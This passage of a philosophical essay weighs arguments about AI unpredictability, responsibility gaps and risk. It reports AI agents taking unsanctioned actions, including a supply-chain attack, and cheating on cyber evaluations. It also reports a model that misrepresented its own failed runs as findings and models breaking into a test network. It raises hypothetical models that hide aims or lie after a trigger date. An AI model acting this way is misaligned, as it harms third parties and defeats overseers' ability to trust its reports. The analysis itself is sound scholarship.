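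People are in much the same position as the robot. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about a human guard who checks the code by hand. But if the guard follows definite steps, a Turing machine can follow them too, and the theorem applies to both. The argument is a reason to prefer human soldiers to robots only if people can do something that no algorithm can, and nobody has shown that.

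The case also depends on having only two options. In practice, the railway could release the engineer and refuse to install her software until she proved that it was safe. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that producers of AI products supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

So the conclusion is true of some idealised machines, but no human meets its standard either. Most people wouldn't call a guard wicked for shooting the villain when the rusty switch was about to save everyone. A case against armed robots has to show either that they would choose worse than soldiers do or that people shouldn't hand over such choices at all, and the halting theorem supports neither claim.

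In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to the machine's own deliberation. His example is a drone that has learned from data about human behaviour to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has already decided to bomb an enemy base when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields, so it must reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out its earlier decision and strike without having chosen to. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" can guarantee that the drone will reach a new decision, and that a machine without that guarantee is not a moral agent.

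The halting theorem doesn't rule out checking this particular drone. Its designers don't need a checker anyway, because a timer similar to Melo and colleagues' step counter could make the drone turn away whenever two seconds pass without a new decision. The strike in the example happens only because the designers let the old decision stand by default.

A timer ensures only that the drone does something by the deadline, and turning away may sometimes be the worse choice. Human pilots face the same problem. People also sometimes freeze, although Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide. If moral agency required being certain to reach a decision, no human would be a moral agent.

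Passamonti has a better point when he says that people cannot read what such a machine has learned, and so cannot tell how it will behave in new situations. Engineers can reduce this ignorance about a particular machine by testing it and studying its network, whereas no amount of study will produce a general method for solving the halting problem.

### Whether unpredictable machines leave nobody responsible

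A court can punish a soldier who breaks the laws of war, and a producer may have to pay compensation when an ordinary product fails. Englert and colleagues point out that an autonomous weapon could fit neither case. They ask who is liable if the weapon has no operator. They also ask whether a drone crossing a border is an error or an act of aggression, and whose. They fear that a government could cite the halting theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a "provably unavoidable exception".

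The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this worry in 2004, in *The responsibility gap*. His examples include a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building and a robot pet that learns to move in new ways. The argument is roughly:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour to a sufficient degree.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can do this.
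3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility. The machine itself could fill that gap only if it governed itself, and being unpredictable does not show that it does.

He didn't need a theorem to show that the makers of a robot pet can't predict what it will do in a particular home, because they don't know what it will meet there. The theorems show that no general method could judge every possible robot, even with all the data. That hardly changes the position of a maker responsible for one robot. If anything, it weakens the maker's excuse, because a firm that knows its tests can't rule out every fault has no right to assume there are none.

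Negligence law has never required anyone to foresee an accident in detail. It usually asks whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula, in which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a limit on a robot pet's speed would cost $2 per toy. Without it, one toy in 10,000 will knock over a child, and the average loss per injury is $50,000. Then P × L is $5, which is more than the $2 cost, so leaving out the limit is negligent. The makers need to know how often such accidents happen, but not which toy will hit which child or how it will have learned to run.

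As people report accidents, more kinds of harm become foreseeable. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. Anyone who now runs a similar test without extra security will find it hard to argue that such harm was unforeseeable.

Strict liability makes foresight matter even less. Someone who keeps a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful. One justification is that the keeper chose to create the risk and benefits from it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the software was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

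The directive lets producers escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may limit this defence. The halting theorem would be poor evidence for it, because a producer would have to show that nobody could have found this defect in this product, and the theorem is a worst-case result about all programs. For the same reason, the theorem would not support a government's claim that a particular killing was provably unavoidable.

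Matthias's argument still partly holds for guilt, as distinct from compensation, because convicting someone of a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using an autonomous weapon is unjust if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A commander who sends out a weapon without any idea whom it will attack can be held responsible for that decision, because it is reckless whatever the weapon then does. Guilt is harder to assign when a commander relied on thorough tests and the weapon still killed civilians. Perhaps nobody is guilty then, as when a well-maintained missile goes astray.

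Much of what remains is a practical problem of finding out who did what. Englert and colleagues propose that:

- every AI system should carry a unique identifier that gives its nation, manufacturer and model
- every autonomous robot should have a registered legal custodian, who answers for what it does
- only governments should own lethal autonomous weapons, and civilians should need a licence for other intelligent machines
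- every system should keep a log that anyone can read, with a digital signature on each entry so that nobody can alter it unnoticed

They insist that none of this is meant to justify autonomous weapons, and they would prefer a ban. The rules would work just as well for predictable machines. If a government can close the responsibility gap with a register of owners, then a limit on computation did not cause that gap.

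### Whether the limits make dangerous machines impossible

Other writers find the limits reassuring. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition and subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, argue that an AI equal or superior to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. With the step to safety included, their argument is:

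1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would allow the model to run on a computer.
3. Therefore, no machine will equal or exceed human intelligence.
4. Only a machine that did so, or that had a will of its own, could take over human society.
5. Therefore, people need not fear that machines will take over.

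The University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches philosophy, gave the first two premises as its reasons when it announced the first edition. According to a summary of that edition quoted in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023), systems more powerful than humans are as impossible as systems "able to 'will' a takeover of human society".

Nothing in Turing's or Wolpert's work establishes the second premise. Chaos makes an exact long-range forecast of a brain impossible in practice, but an intelligent machine doesn't have to forecast or copy a brain. A pocket calculator, for example, adds without any model of the neurons that people use to add.

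Landgrebe and Smith (2023) write in *Why machines do not understand* that computers can at best partly emulate the human mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. But a partial emulation can still be useful. A forecast leaves out nearly everything the atmosphere does, yet the best AI models predict the paths of hurricanes better than the official forecasters. If a partial emulation of human thought is equally useful for writing software or breaking into computers, it can also be dangerous.

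An older version of the argument is harder to defend now that language models hold long conversations on almost any subject. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general intelligence requires the ability to converse as people do, and that no program can emulate this because human behaviour in dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. They did expect useful dialogue systems that fell far short of this. They can reply that language models' conversations only resemble human dialogue, but then their argument rules out only an exact reproduction, and a machine can do a great deal of good or harm without one.

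In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith reject two replies from their critics. The first is theoretical. It relies on theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate any of a very wide class of functions, and on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The second relies on the rapid rise of AI systems' scores on standard tests. Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores are unreliable because the questions leak into the training data, the tests are badly made, and developers optimise for them. They maintain that no model will be able to cope with open-ended environments whose future doesn't statistically resemble their past.

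Both criticisms have some merit. A theorem that a suitable network exists doesn't show that anyone can train it, and leaked questions do inflate scores. But they don't explain the results of a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, it follows many of the best practices for defence, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. OpenAI's models attacked it without human help:

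| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find unplanned routes. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Because the network was new, they can't simply have memorised the answer.

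The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A well-defended company would be harder to break into. Still, the change is striking since April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier simulated attack, on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

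A machine also doesn't need a will to be dangerous, and the harm to its victims is the same whether or not it wants anything in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. A criminal can supply the aim, for example by using it to attack a hospital. Agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. AISI traced its own incident to the model Mythos 5, which carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches victims through software they rely on. AISI also found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra acts this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

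Other recent evidence fits Landgrebe and Smith's view better. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own daily work and graded them as it would grade its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none met that standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that in an earlier round of the project, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

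Landgrebe and Smith would predict this weakness, but it is shrinking. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could now do it acceptably most of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. A project counts as a success only if a paying client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and 15.8% in the later results. METR, another group that tests AI models, found a similar improvement in skills that matter in AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these skills are also becoming harder to measure.

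Machines could be dangerous even if they never match people at everything, because harm depends on what a machine can do in a particular area. For example, a model can be excellent at breaking into networks, a task with a clear test of success, while being a poor judge of research. To gain power over people, a machine would need some advantage over its opponents, but not a perfect model of society, since its opponents don't have one either.

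The second premise is even a reason for more caution. If nobody can model the human brain or society well enough, nobody can predict how people will react to a new machine or what it will do among them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the difficulty of modelling complex systems limits what machines can do, but it also limits the people who have to supervise the machines.

### Whether the lack of a guarantee is a reason not to build

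The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of limits. In the 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* and several earlier papers, he argues that nobody has shown advanced AI to be controllable, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build it. His case comes down to this:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a highly capable machine will stay safe and under control.
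2. If such a machine did go wrong, the result could be a catastrophe.
3. It is wrong to build something that could cause a catastrophe without a guarantee that it won't.
4. Therefore, nobody should build such machines.

Yampolskiy supports the first premise with his own arguments as well as the theorems on certification. He argues, for example, that if you could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than you, you could make the same decisions yourself, so the system would not be more intelligent. This is plausible for specific actions. But a beginner who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still predict the result of the game, and safety often depends on results.

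Another argument starts from the order "Disobey!". A machine can obey it only by disobeying it, so no machine can carry out every order. The order resembles the question "Will your answer be no?", which no device can answer correctly. It matters just as little in practice, because an owner whose machine fails only at contradictory orders has not lost control of it.

Yampolskiy's example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop is more instructive. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. A more helpful one waits for a safe place, and a still more helpful one infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next service station. An extremely confident one might take the passenger to a gym without being asked. Each step gives the car more discretion and the passenger less direct control. This trade-off would exist even if every program were easy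 to predict.

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy that first appeared in 2021, sorts the theorems into five groups, according to whether the obstacle is logical deduction, cases that nobody can tell apart, generalising from limited data, conflicts between goals, or too much computation. They conclude that the results based on deduction rule out guarantees of 100% security. They also find that some theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit where they apply. The survey therefore supports the first premise only in its strictest form, and it can't support the third, which is a moral claim about how much risk is acceptable.

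The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a different conclusion, that aligning AI with human values is hopeless. He published a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. His argument is:

1. Researchers can test a language model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.
2. Whatever they observe fits endlessly many things the model could have learned, some harmless and some not.
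3. Therefore, no test can reliably show that a model is aligned.

Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The two behave identically before that date. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. He thinks looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers interpret what they find using the same limited evidence. He adds that models can often detect when someone is testing them, and that a model with harmful aims would have good reason to hide them.

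Arvan exaggerates when he calls the number of possible prompts uncountably large. A model that accepts at most a million word fragments, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different full-length prompts. That number is finite, though far too large for anyone to test every prompt.

A more important objection is that Arvan's argument would apply equally to everything people learn from experience, which philosophers call the problem of induction. All the evidence that bread nourishes also fits the theory that bread nourishes only until next Tuesday. People reasonably prefer the simpler theory unless they have a specific reason to suspect that the other is true. They may have such a reason with a model, since its training could have rewarded it for looking honest. To find out whether it did, researchers have to study that training and the model itself, which is the kind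 of work Arvan calls a fool's errand.

In Scientific American, he recommends treating AI as societies treat people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. His own remedy also relies on induction, because it can work only if someone can predict from a model's past behaviour how it will respond to rewards and threats. If no evidence can support predictions about a model's future behaviour, deterrence is as hopeless as alignment.

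The best general reply to both writers is that people accept many dangerous things without proof that they are safe. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never collapse, so they build it to carry more than the heaviest load they expect, inspect it, and close it if cracks appear. Regulators approve drugs after trials on a few thousand patients, although a rare side effect may show up only later. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on their training and record, although nobody can read a surgeon's brain to rule out a future crime. If it were always wrong to take a serious risk without a guarantee, people would have to stop building bridges, approving drugs and performing surgery.

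The comparison fails where the methods that make bridges, drugs and surgeons acceptable don't work for a machine, most obviously in testing. A bridge carries loads the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model's good test results may partly reflect the test rather than how the model behaves outside it.

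Copying also matters because every copy of a model has the same faults, whereas one surgeon's dishonesty doesn't make other surgeons dishonest. A side effect that strikes one patient in a million will cause about 100 cases among 100 million patients, but these are spread over months, so doctors have time to notice. If a certain date or news event triggers a fault in a model, all 100 million copies may fail on the same day.

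Experience with earlier models also goes out of date quickly. Bridge steel behaves the same from one year to the next, but in about eight months AI models went from occasionally breaking into AISI's weakly defended network to breaking into its hardest one every time. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge to learn how to build the next one, but nobody could learn from a disaster that left no one to investigate it.

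A weaker version of Yampolskiy's third premise takes account of all this. Under this version, nobody should put a machine in a position to do great harm unless either tests can show that the risk is small or people can stop and undo the harm. This would allow a railway switch whose software a computer has checked, and an AI assistant whose work somebody reviews before using it. It would forbid giving today's language models unsupervised control of a power grid or of weapons that nobody can call back. Whether it forbids building more capable models at all depends on how likely they are to escape such restrictions, and people who agree about every theorem still disagree widely about that.
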